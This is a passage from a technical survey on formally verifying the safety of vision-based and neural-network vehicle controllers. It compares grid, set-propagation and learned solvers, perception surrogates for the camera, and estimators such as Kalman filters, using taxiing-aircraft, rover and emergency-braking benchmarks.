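A cart that starts in the middle can reach the limit after 1.15 seconds, and one that starts 0.2 metres to the right can reach it after 0.92 seconds. A fixed timer would have to use the shortest safe time for every starting point, but the table lets the cart stay dark longer when it starts near the middle.

In the rover simulations, Lin and colleagues applied the rule from the same starting states that had led to collisions in the dark. Both controllers now avoided the obstacles and still drove without lights for significant periods. The lights came on slightly earlier for the network than for the planner. Loose limits may explain part of that difference, in which case a tighter verification would save energy without changing the network.

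The guarantee also depends on the time horizon of B₀. Choi and colleagues note that a tube guarantees safety only over its own horizon, and that one remedy is to extend the horizon until the tube stops changing. A rover that uses a 5-second B₀ could switch on its lights in a state from which it cannot avoid a collision 6 seconds later.

The assumption that headlights reset the error to zero is harder to justify. Visual odometry measures only movement, so better light slows the growth of the error but does not remove accumulated error. A real rover would also need a map or known landmarks to correct its position, and some error would remain. The same method can allow for this remaining error if B₀ is computed with it and the error in the dark starts at that value instead of zero.

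## Choosing a solver: grids or propagated sets

A grid solver computed the unsafe sets for the aircraft and the rover. A set-propagation tool can use the same closed-loop map h(x, d, e). It scales better to many state variables, but its errors have a different source and can be much larger.

### How each solver uses the map

A grid solver minimises ∇V · h at each grid point, so it handles one true state at a time. At each step, a set-propagation tool takes a whole set of true states, adds every permitted error to every state in it, bounds the commands for the resulting estimates, and bounds where those commands and the disturbance can take the set.

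The tool has to remember which commands go with which states. Take the cart on the rail, with a gain of 2, position errors up to 0.3 metres, wind drift up to 0.4 metres per second and an update every 0.1 seconds. If the cart is within r metres of the middle, its commanded speed is at most 2(r + 0.3). A tool that keeps only this limit has to assume that a cart at the far right might drive further right at full speed. Its next bound is

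r + 0.1·(2(r + 0.3) + 0.4) = 1.2r + 0.1

Starting from 0.1 metres, this bound reaches 3.2 metres after one second and keeps growing. A tool that substitutes the command into the dynamics before computing bounds gets 0.8r + 0.1 instead, which never exceeds 0.5 metres. Both calculations use the same cart and error set, but the first makes a stable loop look unstable.

A grid solver avoids this problem because it bounds the commands separately at each state. It also easily handles a controller that jumps between commands, whereas a solver that propagates sets has to split any set that straddles a jump in two.

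### Where the errors come from

A grid solver's error comes from discretisation, because it stores the value function only at the grid points and estimates it everywhere else. Suppose a vehicle drives to the right at constant speed toward an obstacle 0.2 metres wide. The grid points are also 0.2 metres apart, and one lies at the obstacle's centre, where the margin is −0.1 metres. The vehicle covers half the grid spacing in each time step, so a simple solver averages the values at the current point and the next one to the right. It then keeps the smaller of that average and the margin at the current point.

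A vehicle that starts 0.8 metres before the centre and drives for eight steps ends up in the middle of the obstacle, so the true value is −0.1. The solver returns about +0.01 and labels the starting state safe, because each round of averaging smooths out some of the sharp dip the obstacle makes in the value function.

Practical solvers use better formulas, and the obstacles in practical problems usually span many grid points. But the error can still have either sign, so a grid result is sound only up to its numerical error, which has to be checked separately.

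Apart from rounding, the only error in set propagation is that the computed set is too large, mainly because of the wrapping effect. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) notes that this makes tight guarantees hard to obtain efficiently over long horizons or from large starting sets.

Propagated sets are especially prone to wrapping when the vehicle turns. If a rover's heading is uncertain, its leftmost possible positions occur with headings that point left, so the true set is slanted. An axis-aligned box around that set also contains states on the far left with headings that point right, which the rover can't reach but the next step must still propagate.

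### A direct comparison

Lin and colleagues measured the difference on a simplified version of their rover problem. They ran their own method and NNV 2.0, a widely used set-based tool from 2023, on the same neural-network controller, which has two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The rover drives toward a goal at 1 metre per second, and a round obstacle of radius 1 metre lies in its path. Each estimated position coordinate can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, and the estimated heading by up to 0.1 radians.

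Lin and colleagues cut the obstacle into 100 slices by heading, then used NNV to run the motion backward in time from them. At each step, NNV bounded the network's commands with star sets, moved the states with zonotopes and enclosed the result in a box. The table gives the size of the computed unsafe set, in square metres times radians. The last column, added here for comparison, is a bound that ignores the controller and counts every state within 1 + T metres of the obstacle's centre, since the rover can travel at most T metres in T seconds.

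| Horizon T (s) | Lin and colleagues | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Speed limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 44.4 |
| 1.0 | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 79.0 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 123.4 |
| 2.0 | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 177.7 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 241.8 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect. However, both sets contain the obstacle, which accounts for 19.7 units at every horizon and pulls the early ratios toward 1. Without the obstacle, NNV's set is 3.6 to 4.1 times as large as the other at every horizon, with no clear trend. Most of the relative excess is therefore already present after half a second.

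The last column shows that NNV's unsafe set is larger at every horizon than the one that follows from the speed limit alone, so analyzing the network did not reduce the total volume. A tighter setting, which moves each piece of the set separately and skips the box, still gave a volume of about 81 units at one second, 2.04 times Lin and colleagues' volume. Beyond one second, the number of pieces grew too fast for the computation to finish.

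These results show that NNV 2.0, used in this way, is a poor choice for this problem. They are weaker evidence about set propagation in general. The team that developed one of the two methods ran the comparison, on a single problem with three state variables, and used NNV for a task that suits grids. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes that tools of this kind are not naturally suited to backward analysis. A forward run from a small set of starting states would have been a fairer test of their strengths.

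The running times are hard to compare because the hardware differed. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. Lin and colleagues' method took about 27 seconds on one graphics processor, 17 of them to bound the network's commands and 10 to compute the value function.

NNV also has a newer version. VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary* lists additions including support for graph neural networks, a benchmark for malware classifiers and better setup diagnostics. These would not affect the rover, so only a new run could show whether version 3.0 does better on it.

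### What a grid costs

The advantage of a grid disappears as the number of state variables grows. With 100 points per variable, each extra variable multiplies the number of points by 100. The table extrapolates from Lin and colleagues' three-variable runs, which took 2 seconds to compute the aircraft's value function and 17 seconds to compute the bounds on the rover's network.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V | Computing V | Bounding the network |
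|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 MB | 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 MB | 3 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 40 GB | 6 hours | 2 days |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 TB | 23 days | 197 days |

These times are underestimates, because each point also takes more work when there are more variables. Memory is the more immediate obstacle, since a single copy of the value function for six variables takes 4 terabytes, far more than one graphics processor holds.

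A finer grid also takes much more computation. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points along each axis and usually halves the time step. This multiplies the work by 16 with three variables and by 128 with six.

A longer horizon, by contrast, only adds time steps, so computing the aircraft's value function over 40 seconds instead of 20 would take about twice as long.

### Learned value functions

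A learned solver replaces the grid with a neural network W(x,t) that approximates the value function. The best-known example is DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021. During training, it picks random states and times, computes how badly W violates the variational inequality there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. Its memory use depends mainly on the size of the network instead of growing exponentially with the number of state variables. Lin and colleagues name learning-based tools as a way to scale their method.

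A network with low training error can be accurate on average and still miss a small region of unsafe states, so its output needs a further check.

One option is to simulate runs from random states that the network labels safe. If 6,905 independent runs all succeed, then with 99.9% confidence fewer than 0.1% of the states in that region would fail in the same kind of simulation. Borquez and colleagues relied on a sampled bound for their six-variable rocket landing.

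Sampling is less convincing when the controller is fixed and an adversary picks the errors, because the simulated errors would naturally be the ones that are worst according to W. If W is wrong, these may be too mild, and a run can succeed in simulation although other permitted errors would make it fail. This problem doesn't arise when the only choice is the controller's, because a bad W then gives a bad controller, and the simulated runs can only look worse than what is achievable.

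A worst-case guarantee requires bounds that hold at every state and time a run can visit. Suppose someone proves that

W(x,t) ≤ l(x) + η

D_t W + min over d and e of ∇W · h(x, d, e) ≥ −ε

The second bound means that W falls by at most ε per second along any run, whatever the adversary does. The first means that the true margin is never more than η below W. Together they show that a run from x at time t₀ always keeps a margin of at least

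W(x,t₀) − ε·(T − t₀) − η

Every state where this number is positive is safe, even if W is a poor approximation of the true value function. With ε = 0.05 metres per second, η = 0.1 metres and a 20-second horizon, W has to exceed 1.1 metres. That margin would be acceptable for the taxiing aircraft, which has at most 10 metres to spare.

A network verifier could try to prove the two bounds by dividing the states and times into boxes and checking each one. The number of boxes may again grow exponentially with the number of variables, although large boxes can be enough where W is smooth.

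### Set-based tools in 2026

The best public evidence on set-based tools comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition whose organisers deliberately do not rank the entries. For the neural-network controller category, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, which their developers applied to 12 benchmarks. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026.

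The competition's standard model gives the network the true state, so to verify a perception-driven controller with one of these tools, an engineer has to add the estimation error as another input. How a tool treats the update schedule is also relevant when choosing one. The benchmarks hold each command until the next update, but immrax assumes the controller responds continuously. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, attribute differing results on two benchmarks to immrax's different abstraction of the problem.

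*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents CLIPPER, which applies the branching method of network verifiers to the whole closed loop. CLIPPER bounds the controller's neurons as α,β-CROWN does, and it also encloses the nonlinear parts of the dynamics between linear functions, so several time steps of the controller and dynamics form one large network. Linear bounds propagated through this network preserve the dependence of each command on the state that caused it.

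If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the problem on the sign of a neuron's input or on the range of a state variable, either at the start or partway through the run. With the same number of splits, allowing splits partway through the run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, all converted to discrete time. CLIPPER produced a result on 10, CORA on 8 and immrax on 7. The table shows some of the running times in seconds, with a dash for an inconclusive result.

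| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – |

(The airplane violates its specification, so its times are for computing the reachable sets, not for proving safety.)

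The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty here. CLIPPER handled a 12-variable airplane in under 15 seconds, but no tool handled the 12-variable quadrotor or a docking spacecraft with only 4 variables.

The unicycle is the system most like the taxiing aircraft and the rover, since it also moves in the direction of a changing heading. CORA was six times faster on it than CLIPPER and computed a tighter set. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER outputs axis-aligned boxes, which fit loosely when the set turns (the wrapping effect), while CORA's zonotopes can slant.

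The forward proof for the unicycle covers a starting set only 5 centimetres wide in each direction and 0.01 radians in heading. Covering the rover's whole map with sets of that size would take about 50 million runs. An engineer who needs to certify one parking position can still use a forward proof, but mapping all unsafe states calls for a backward method.

FABRIC computes forward sets from the starting states for most of the horizon and backward sets from the failure set for the last few steps. If the forward sets avoid the failure set, and the last forward set avoids every backward set, no run can fail. This helps because the forward set is largest at the end of the run, where each step takes the most computation and is the least precise.

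On a 50-step unicycle problem with a large network, replacing the last three forward steps with backward ones cut the time for the safety proof from 49 minutes to 7. Compared with forward analysis alone, combining forward and backward steps took about three times as long on an easy problem, a cart on a spring, but was about 1.7 times faster for attitude control. Akinwande and colleagues have since used the same combination with an image generator in the loop, which took 1,043 GPU-hours for a system with two state variables.

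In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) aim for speed on larger systems. The polynomials in ordinary Taylor models vary in length and grow quickly with the number of variables, which makes them poorly suited to graphics processors. Shen and Chou restrict the polynomial to linear terms, plus optional terms that multiply a variable by time, and put everything else into the error interval. For 72 variables, the largest case they evaluate, the linear part has about 5,300 coefficients. A full quadratic would have about 200,000, and a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10¹⁴⁴ points.

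With the fixed format, the processor can analyse many starting sets or plans at once, fast enough to replan while a robot is moving. CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, bounds the controller network's output. In Shen and Chou's problem statement, however, estimation error is uncertainty about the starting state. An adversary who can choose a new error at every update is stronger, so the sets would have to be larger.

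### Which solver to try first

The table suggests a starting point for each kind of problem. The limits on size are rough, as the docking spacecraft shows.

| State variables | Controller | Horizon | Guarantee needed | Solver to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Formula or table of commands | Short or long | A verdict on every state, with some numerical error | Grid with the exact Hamiltonian |
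| Up to 4 | Neural network | Short or long | A verdict on every state, with some numerical error | Grid with bounds on the commands |
| Up to 12 | Neural network | Up to about 50 steps | A proof for one small starting set | CORA if the vehicle turns, otherwise CLIPPER |
| Up to 6 | ReLU network | Long enough that the last forward steps become slow or loose | A proof for one small starting set | Forward and backward analysis combined, as in FABRIC |
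| Dozens | Neural network | Short | A proof for one small starting set | Fixed-format Taylor models on a graphics processor |
| 5 or more | Any that can be simulated | Short or long | Statistical evidence about many states | Learned value function, tested against several kinds of adversary |
| 5 or more | Formula or network that a verifier can bound | Short, because the lost margin grows with time | A proof for many states | Learned value function with proven ε and η |

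## Modelling the camera instead of bounding its error

An error box allows the same errors everywhere, whatever the camera sees. The alternative is to keep the image in the loop. A perception surrogate is a generative model g that stands in for the camera during verification. It takes the state x and a few hidden variables z and produces an image. The hidden variables account for whatever makes two images differ at the same state, such as the light. With g in place of the observation map p, the closed-loop map becomes

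h(x, d, z) = f(x, π(q(g(x, z))), d)

The adversary now chooses z from a fixed set Z instead of choosing the error, so an error can occur at a state only if some allowed scene causes it there.

The cart on the rail shows how much this can gain. Suppose glare makes the camera misjudge the distance from the middle by up to 20%, so that x̂ = (1 + z)x with z between −0.2 and 0.2. If the rail extends 1.5 metres each way, the largest error is 0.3 metres. With a gain of 2 and wind drift of up to 0.4 metres per second, an error box of that size gives the earlier bound of 0.5 metres. Keeping z in the model gives

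ẋ = −2(1 + z)x + d

The adversary does best with z = −0.2, and the cart settles within 0.4/1.6 = 0.25 metres of the middle. This bound is half the one obtained from the box, because the error shrinks as the cart nears the middle and the box doesn't include that effect.

However, the guarantee covers only the images that the surrogate g can produce. Using g requires an assumption about every pixel, rather than about the few numbers that an error box bounds.

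### From a runway generator to an unrolled loop

Katz and colleagues applied this idea to the taxiing aircraft in 2021, using a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) as the surrogate. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In this conditional version, the generator also received the state. Two hidden variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8, accounted for the remaining variation in the images.

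To make verification feasible, they shrank the colour images from 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels and trained a smaller network to imitate the generator. They joined this network to the vision network to form a single network with four inputs: position, heading and the two hidden variables. They then divided the state space into 128 × 128 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. Because the guarantee covers only generated images, they also proposed a recall metric to measure how much of the range of plausible images the generator captures.

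Cai and colleagues identified two sources of excess in the computed sets. Within a step, the method lost the link between the aircraft's heading and its steering command. After each step, it rounded the reachable set up to whole cells, and these additions accumulated. To preserve the link, they composed the generator, the controller and the dynamics into one function and analysed that. To reduce the rounding, they unrolled the loop by joining several steps into one large network and rounding only at the end.

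From one starting cell, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 25. For a starting set that spans the whole runway, the reachable set settled at 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition and 240 with two-step unrolling. But Cai and colleagues report that unrolling two steps raised computing time from 51 to 3,955 hours.

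### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must stop before reaching a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. A vision network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and a second network converts this estimate and the true speed into a braking command 20 times a second. The state space has 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The surrogate for the greyscale version is a GAN with four hidden variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01.

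Simulation found unsafe starting states in 3,463 cells. Of the others, Cai and colleagues verified none with composition alone, 384 by unrolling two steps and 2,669 by unrolling three. This left 3,868 cells unresolved.

Composition alone fails even for a car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at 0.3 metres per second or less. The car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, but it can still cross into the next cell if it starts at the edge. After rounding, the analysis must assume that the car could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far edge, and that it has regained any speed it lost. The computed set can therefore advance by a full cell at every step, as if the car were driving at 12 metres per second, until it reaches the obstacle. Unrolling gives the car time to stop before the rounding happens.

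A slower controller was easier to verify because the car moves further between roundings. With three-step unrolling, the unresolved share fell from 38.7% at 20 commands per second to 7.4% at 10 and 3.5% at 5. But the slower controllers were slightly less safe: the number of cells that simulation found unsafe rose by 1.7% at 10 commands per second and 4.4% at 5.

### A renderer with physical inputs

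The hidden variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or light a range of ±0.01 in them covers. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues proposed stochastic world models, which are surrogates whose hidden variables are physical quantities. For the colour version of the braking problem, the only hidden variable is the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

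The model produces an image in three stages:

1. A linear layer turns the state into a coarse 4 × 4 feature map with 32 channels.
2. Three further stages each double the resolution, up to 32 × 32.
3. The hidden variables rescale and shift each channel, once in the last feature map and once in the image itself.

If m is a value in a channel, the last stage replaces it with

(1 + γ(z))·m + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of z (plus a constant) that are the same across the whole channel. The state therefore controls where things are in the image, and the hidden variables control how they look. This suits changes in brightness and colour better than, say, shadows that lengthen as the sun sinks.

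Akinwande and colleagues chose layers that network verifiers can bound well. The product γ(z)·m is the hardest part, because both factors vary. If γ is at least γ_low and m is at least m_low, then (γ − γ_low)(m − m_low) cannot be negative, and multiplying this out gives

γm ≥ γ_low·m + m_low·γ − γ_low·m_low

The right-hand side is linear, so the verifier can use it as it uses the straight lines that bound a ReLU. Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure. The lower and upper limits are each off by at most a quarter of the product of the ranges of γ and m, so halving both ranges divides this maximum error by four.

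The colour model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, using frames from the CARLA driving simulator. The table compares the surrogates on test images. Pixel error is the root mean square difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity measures how well a surrogate preserves the shapes in the scene, and identical images score 1.

| Problem | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
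|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

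The colour braking comparison somewhat favours the world model, which received each frame's true sun altitude while the GAN's hidden variables stayed at the middle of their range. The taxiing result is more convincing because the simplified GAN did worse even though it was derived from a model trained on all the images, including the test images.

### Falsification, forward, symbolic and backward analysis

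Akinwande and colleagues then try to settle each cell with a sequence of methods:

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random starting states and choices of z. If any run hits the obstacle, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. Forward analysis bounds the images, the commands and the next states, one step at a time. If the bounds are too loose, the procedure tunes the slopes of its linear limits and splits the cell into as many as 36 smaller ones, or 144 for three cells of the greyscale version.
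3. Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps and bounds them together, as Cai and colleagues do.
4. Backward analysis checks, as in FABRIC, that no run from the last usable forward set can end in a collision.

A cell is verified once the car's highest possible speed falls to zero while its smallest possible distance is still positive. The analysis covers up to 11.9 seconds, which is long enough for any run to finish. Even without braking, a car in this model slows by 2.53 metres per second every second, so it would stop from 30 metres per second in just under 11.9 seconds.

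The greyscale results in the table use Cai and colleagues' own GAN, so the improvement there comes from the verification procedure rather than a better camera model.

| Outcome | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by basic forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified after tuning and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
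| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure verified 6,536 cells on the greyscale version and left none unresolved. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified took less than 10 GPU-hours, and almost all the remaining time went to the cells they had left unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues quote 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method. But Cai and colleagues give that figure for a controller that brakes 10 times a second, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

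On the colour version, the procedure settled over 80% of the cells. All but three of the remaining cells have yet to be analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They could not test the earlier colour GAN in the same way because the verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 graphics processor.

### How much of the grid depends on the camera

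These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the camera makes no difference in most of the grid. A count using the benchmark's dynamics shows that the car stops in time from about 3,780 cells even if it never brakes. About 3,300 others contain a state from which even full braking, at 7.93 metres per second squared, cannot stop it in time. The verdict depends on the controller in only the remaining 2,900 or so cells.

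On the greyscale version, backward analysis verified 3,774 cells, including every cell that Cai and colleagues verified. Nearly the same number of cells need no braking. If they are the same cells, the earlier method proved safety only where the car would have stopped anyway, and the main advance is the other 2,762 cells, where the proof has to show that the controller brakes in time.

For the colour version, the dynamics alone can settle about 71% of the grid. If the procedure has settled all of those cells, it has also settled about 1,100 of the 2,900 cells where the camera matters, a little under 40%.

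### The cost of attention

The colour result also relies on a change to the vision network. The original benchmark estimates distance with an attention layer, which lets every part of the image influence every other part. Network verifiers bound attention loosely, so Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network, which combines only neighbouring pixels at each layer. They then compared three networks on the same block of cells, using about 10 GPU-hours for each.

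| Vision network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

At nearly equal network size and accuracy, attention halved the number of verified cells. The full-sized attention network was more than twice as accurate but took about an hour per cell to verify. At that rate, the 2,900 cells that depend on the controller would take about 2,800 GPU-hours. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

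### A sun that moves between frames

Each training drive had a single sun altitude, but during verification the sun can jump from the horizon to overhead within 0.05 seconds. This brings back some of the conservatism of the error box.

One remedy is to make z part of the state, with ż = 0, so that the adversary chooses it once and cannot change it. This adds a dimension to the state space. An approximation that needs less computation is to divide the sun's range into ten bands of 9 degrees and verify each band separately. This creates ten times as many problems, but each would have tighter image bounds. Fixing the light completely would leave out some real events, such as driving into the shadow of a bridge.

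The certificate also does not cover conditions that z leaves out. All the colour training images come from one simulated town, and the sun's altitude is the only condition the model can vary. Modelling rain or a dirty lens would require additional hidden variables and training images.

### Surrogates without hidden variables

If each state has only one possible image, z is unnecessary. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a network that maps the state directly to a 96 × 96 image. Training penalises pixel differences between the real and generated images, and also any difference between the commands that the controller gives for them. The penalty on commands favours details that affect the motion over those that affect only the image's appearance.

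They tested the model on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum upright and driving a weak car up a hill. A revised version of the paper adds a braking problem and reports reachable sets between 2 and 637 times smaller than with a GAN. Bounding the image model and the controller together still caused, on average, 67% to 78% of the remaining excess in the sets, depending on the problem, and the dynamics caused the rest.

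A model with no hidden variables cannot represent a change in the light, so it suits a simulator with a fixed scene better than an outdoor camera. A separate allowance for the difference between the model and the camera has to cover any real variation.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid a learned camera model altogether. They divide the scene into objects and specify how each one moves in the image when the state changes. For a robot with two linked arms, the first arm's image rotates about a fixed point, and the second arm's image rotates and also moves with the end of the first. With a single object, each pixel is

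α·Y + (1 − α)·Y₀

where Y is the object's colour at that pixel, Y₀ is the background's, and α is 1 where the object covers the pixel and 0 where it does not. If the arm's angle can be anywhere between 40 and 45 degrees, α is uncertain only for pixels near the arm. The method bounds Y and α for each object as linear functions of its movement, combines them into bounds on the whole image and passes these through the controller.

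The bounds contain every image that the stated movements can produce, without relying on a trained generator. Bounding one 100 × 100 colour image took between 4 and 26 seconds, depending on the problem. The method requires a scene that divides cleanly into objects with known movements, which is realistic for a simulated arm but much less so for a road. Estornell and colleagues also note that a real robot would need a further guarantee connecting the simulated scene to the camera.

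### The gap between the surrogate and the camera

No theorem connects Akinwande and colleagues' world model to a real camera, or even to the simulator whose images it imitates. Their evidence is average scores on test images, which can be high even if a few images are badly wrong. The most dangerous mistakes may also affect only a small part of an image. For example, the side marking that caused the taxiing aircraft to steer off the runway covered only part of each image, so a generator that left it out could still have scored well.

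*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption such a theorem needs, which is that for every state and every real scene, some allowed z generates an image within ε of the real one. The adversary then chooses z and may also alter the generated image by up to ε. It can therefore produce every real image, so the computed set contains every state the real system can reach.

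To test the assumption, they searched for the z that best reproduced each test image. The average error fell as the number of hidden variables rose from 2 to 64. But the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible images, which an average cannot provide. More hidden variables also give the adversary more freedom, so a closer match to the camera can make verification harder.

Ma and colleagues save computation elsewhere, by sampling starting states instead of covering them all with cells. They draw N starting states at random and verify each one against every allowed z. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new random start is safe is at least

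(share verified) − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

With the paper's 2,000 sampled starts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3 percentage points, so even a perfect score guarantees only 97%. An exact binomial calculation would raise that guarantee to about 99.85%. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables, so the method can handle a drone whose image generator takes seven, far too many for a grid. But it cannot identify which unsampled starts are unsafe.

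Geng and colleagues measure the gap in the motion instead of the pixels. They run the real system and the model from the same random starting states and record the largest difference between the two trajectories. Conformal prediction turns these differences into a bound that holds for 95% of new runs, and the method enlarges the computed set by that amount. This enlargement reduced the share of successful starting cells that the method could certify. The share fell from 96% to 94% on the hill-climbing problem, from 93% to 65% for the pendulum, and from 85% to 13% for the pole on a cart, because small differences grow quickly when a pole is falling.

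They enlarged only the set at the final step, which is enough to prove that the system ends in its goal. Proving that it never enters a failure set would require enlarging the set at every step.

A third possibility is to measure the gap in the estimate and add a small error box to the surrogate:

x̂ = q(g(x, z)) + r

The residual r is the difference between the vision network's outputs for the real image and for the generated image of the same scene. An engineer could measure r on test images and bound it in the same way as the full error e. The bound covers only the few numbers the controller uses, so the surrogate may get the clouds wrong as long as the vision network ignores them. Comparing r with e also shows whether the surrogate is worth having. If r is nearly as large as e, the surrogate isn't reproducing the mistakes the network makes on real images, and the plain error box would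 give a similar guarantee with much less computation.

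## Estimators with memory and controllers still to be chosen

The map h(x, d, e) cannot represent an estimator with memory, whose next estimate depends on more than the current image. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator on many drones and cars, predicts the present state from its previous estimate and a model of the motion, then corrects the prediction with the latest measurement. An observer with a fixed gain also predicts and corrects, but its correction rule never changes.

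The remedy is to add the estimator's stored numbers to the state:

ẋ = f(x, π(x̂), d)

ṁ = q(m, p(x), n)

Here m is everything the estimator stores, including x̂, and n is the measurement error. The adversary now chooses d and n, but no longer chooses the estimation error e, which follows from the history of the run. If a vision network supplies position readings to a Kalman filter, n is the network's error on one image. An engineer can therefore bound n using separate test images, but can't bound e this way.

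Including the estimator's memory in the closed-loop state adds dimensions. Besides the estimate, a Kalman filter stores a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each estimated variable is and how the errors in different variables are correlated. For three state variables, the estimate takes 3 numbers and the symmetric covariance matrix takes 6. Adding the true state brings the total to 12, and a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁴ points. For six state variables, the total is 33.

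Some filters need fewer than 12 state variables. If the model is linear and the noise levels are fixed, the covariance doesn't depend on the measurements, so an engineer can compute it beforehand as a function of time. An observer with a constant gain has no covariance to store. In both cases, three state variables become six. An extended Kalman filter, which linearises a nonlinear model around its current estimate, needs all 12 because its covariance depends on the route. A particle filter like the one on the small racing car stores far too many guesses to add to the state, so the practical choice is to use error bounds from complete runs.

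### What a fixed error bound costs

A system with one state variable shows how much the joint map can gain. It drifts away from zero unless something controls it, and its sensor is noisy:

ẋ = x + u + d

y = x + n

Both d and n are at most 0.1 in size. The observer has a gain of 3, and the controller acts on its estimate:

dx̂/dt = x̂ + u + 3(y − x̂)

u = −3x̂

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives the motion of the error e = x̂ − x, and substituting the controller into the first gives the motion of the state:

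ė = −2e + 3n − d

ẋ = −2x − 3e + d

With n = −0.1 and d = 0.1, the error approaches −0.2. It can never exceed 0.2 in size if it starts at zero, so 0.2 is the tightest fixed bound. The memoryless map lets the adversary use that error from the first instant, which gives

|x| ≤ 0.35·(1 − exp(−2t))

In the joint map, the error has to build up first. If x and e both start at zero, the same constant inputs are still the worst, but they give only

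|x| ≤ 0.35·(1 − exp(−2t)) − 0.6·t·exp(−2t)

| Time (s) | Largest \|x\|, fixed error bound | Largest \|x\|, joint map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.138 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.349 | 0.345 |

Both bounds tend to 0.35. The excess from the fixed bound, 0.6·t·exp(−2t), is largest at half a second, where it doubles the answer. Over a long horizon the excess almost vanishes, because one constant pair of inputs produces both the largest error and the largest push on x.

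A time-varying error bound works just as well here and needs no extra state variable. If the error starts at zero, |e| is at most 0.2·(1 − exp(−2t)), and using this bound in the memoryless map reproduces the last column exactly. The lunar rover's growing error bound was of this kind. Such a bound requires a known starting error. If the error may already be 0.2 at the start, the joint map also gives 0.221 after half a second. The bound must also grow in the same way on every route, which it does not for an extended Kalman filter.

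### A game played on the belief

When the controller is still to be chosen, Paudel and Borquez's November 2026 method shows the control player only the belief z, which consists of the variables known exactly, the estimates of the others, and the covariance Σ of those estimates. The game leaves out the true values of the estimated variables, so three estimated variables take 9 dimensions instead of 12.

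The motion model moves the belief, and each measurement corrects it. The correction depends on the innovation ν, the unexpected part of a measurement, which is the difference between the measurement and what the filter expected. Nobody knows the innovation in advance, so Paudel and Borquez let the adversary choose it within limits:

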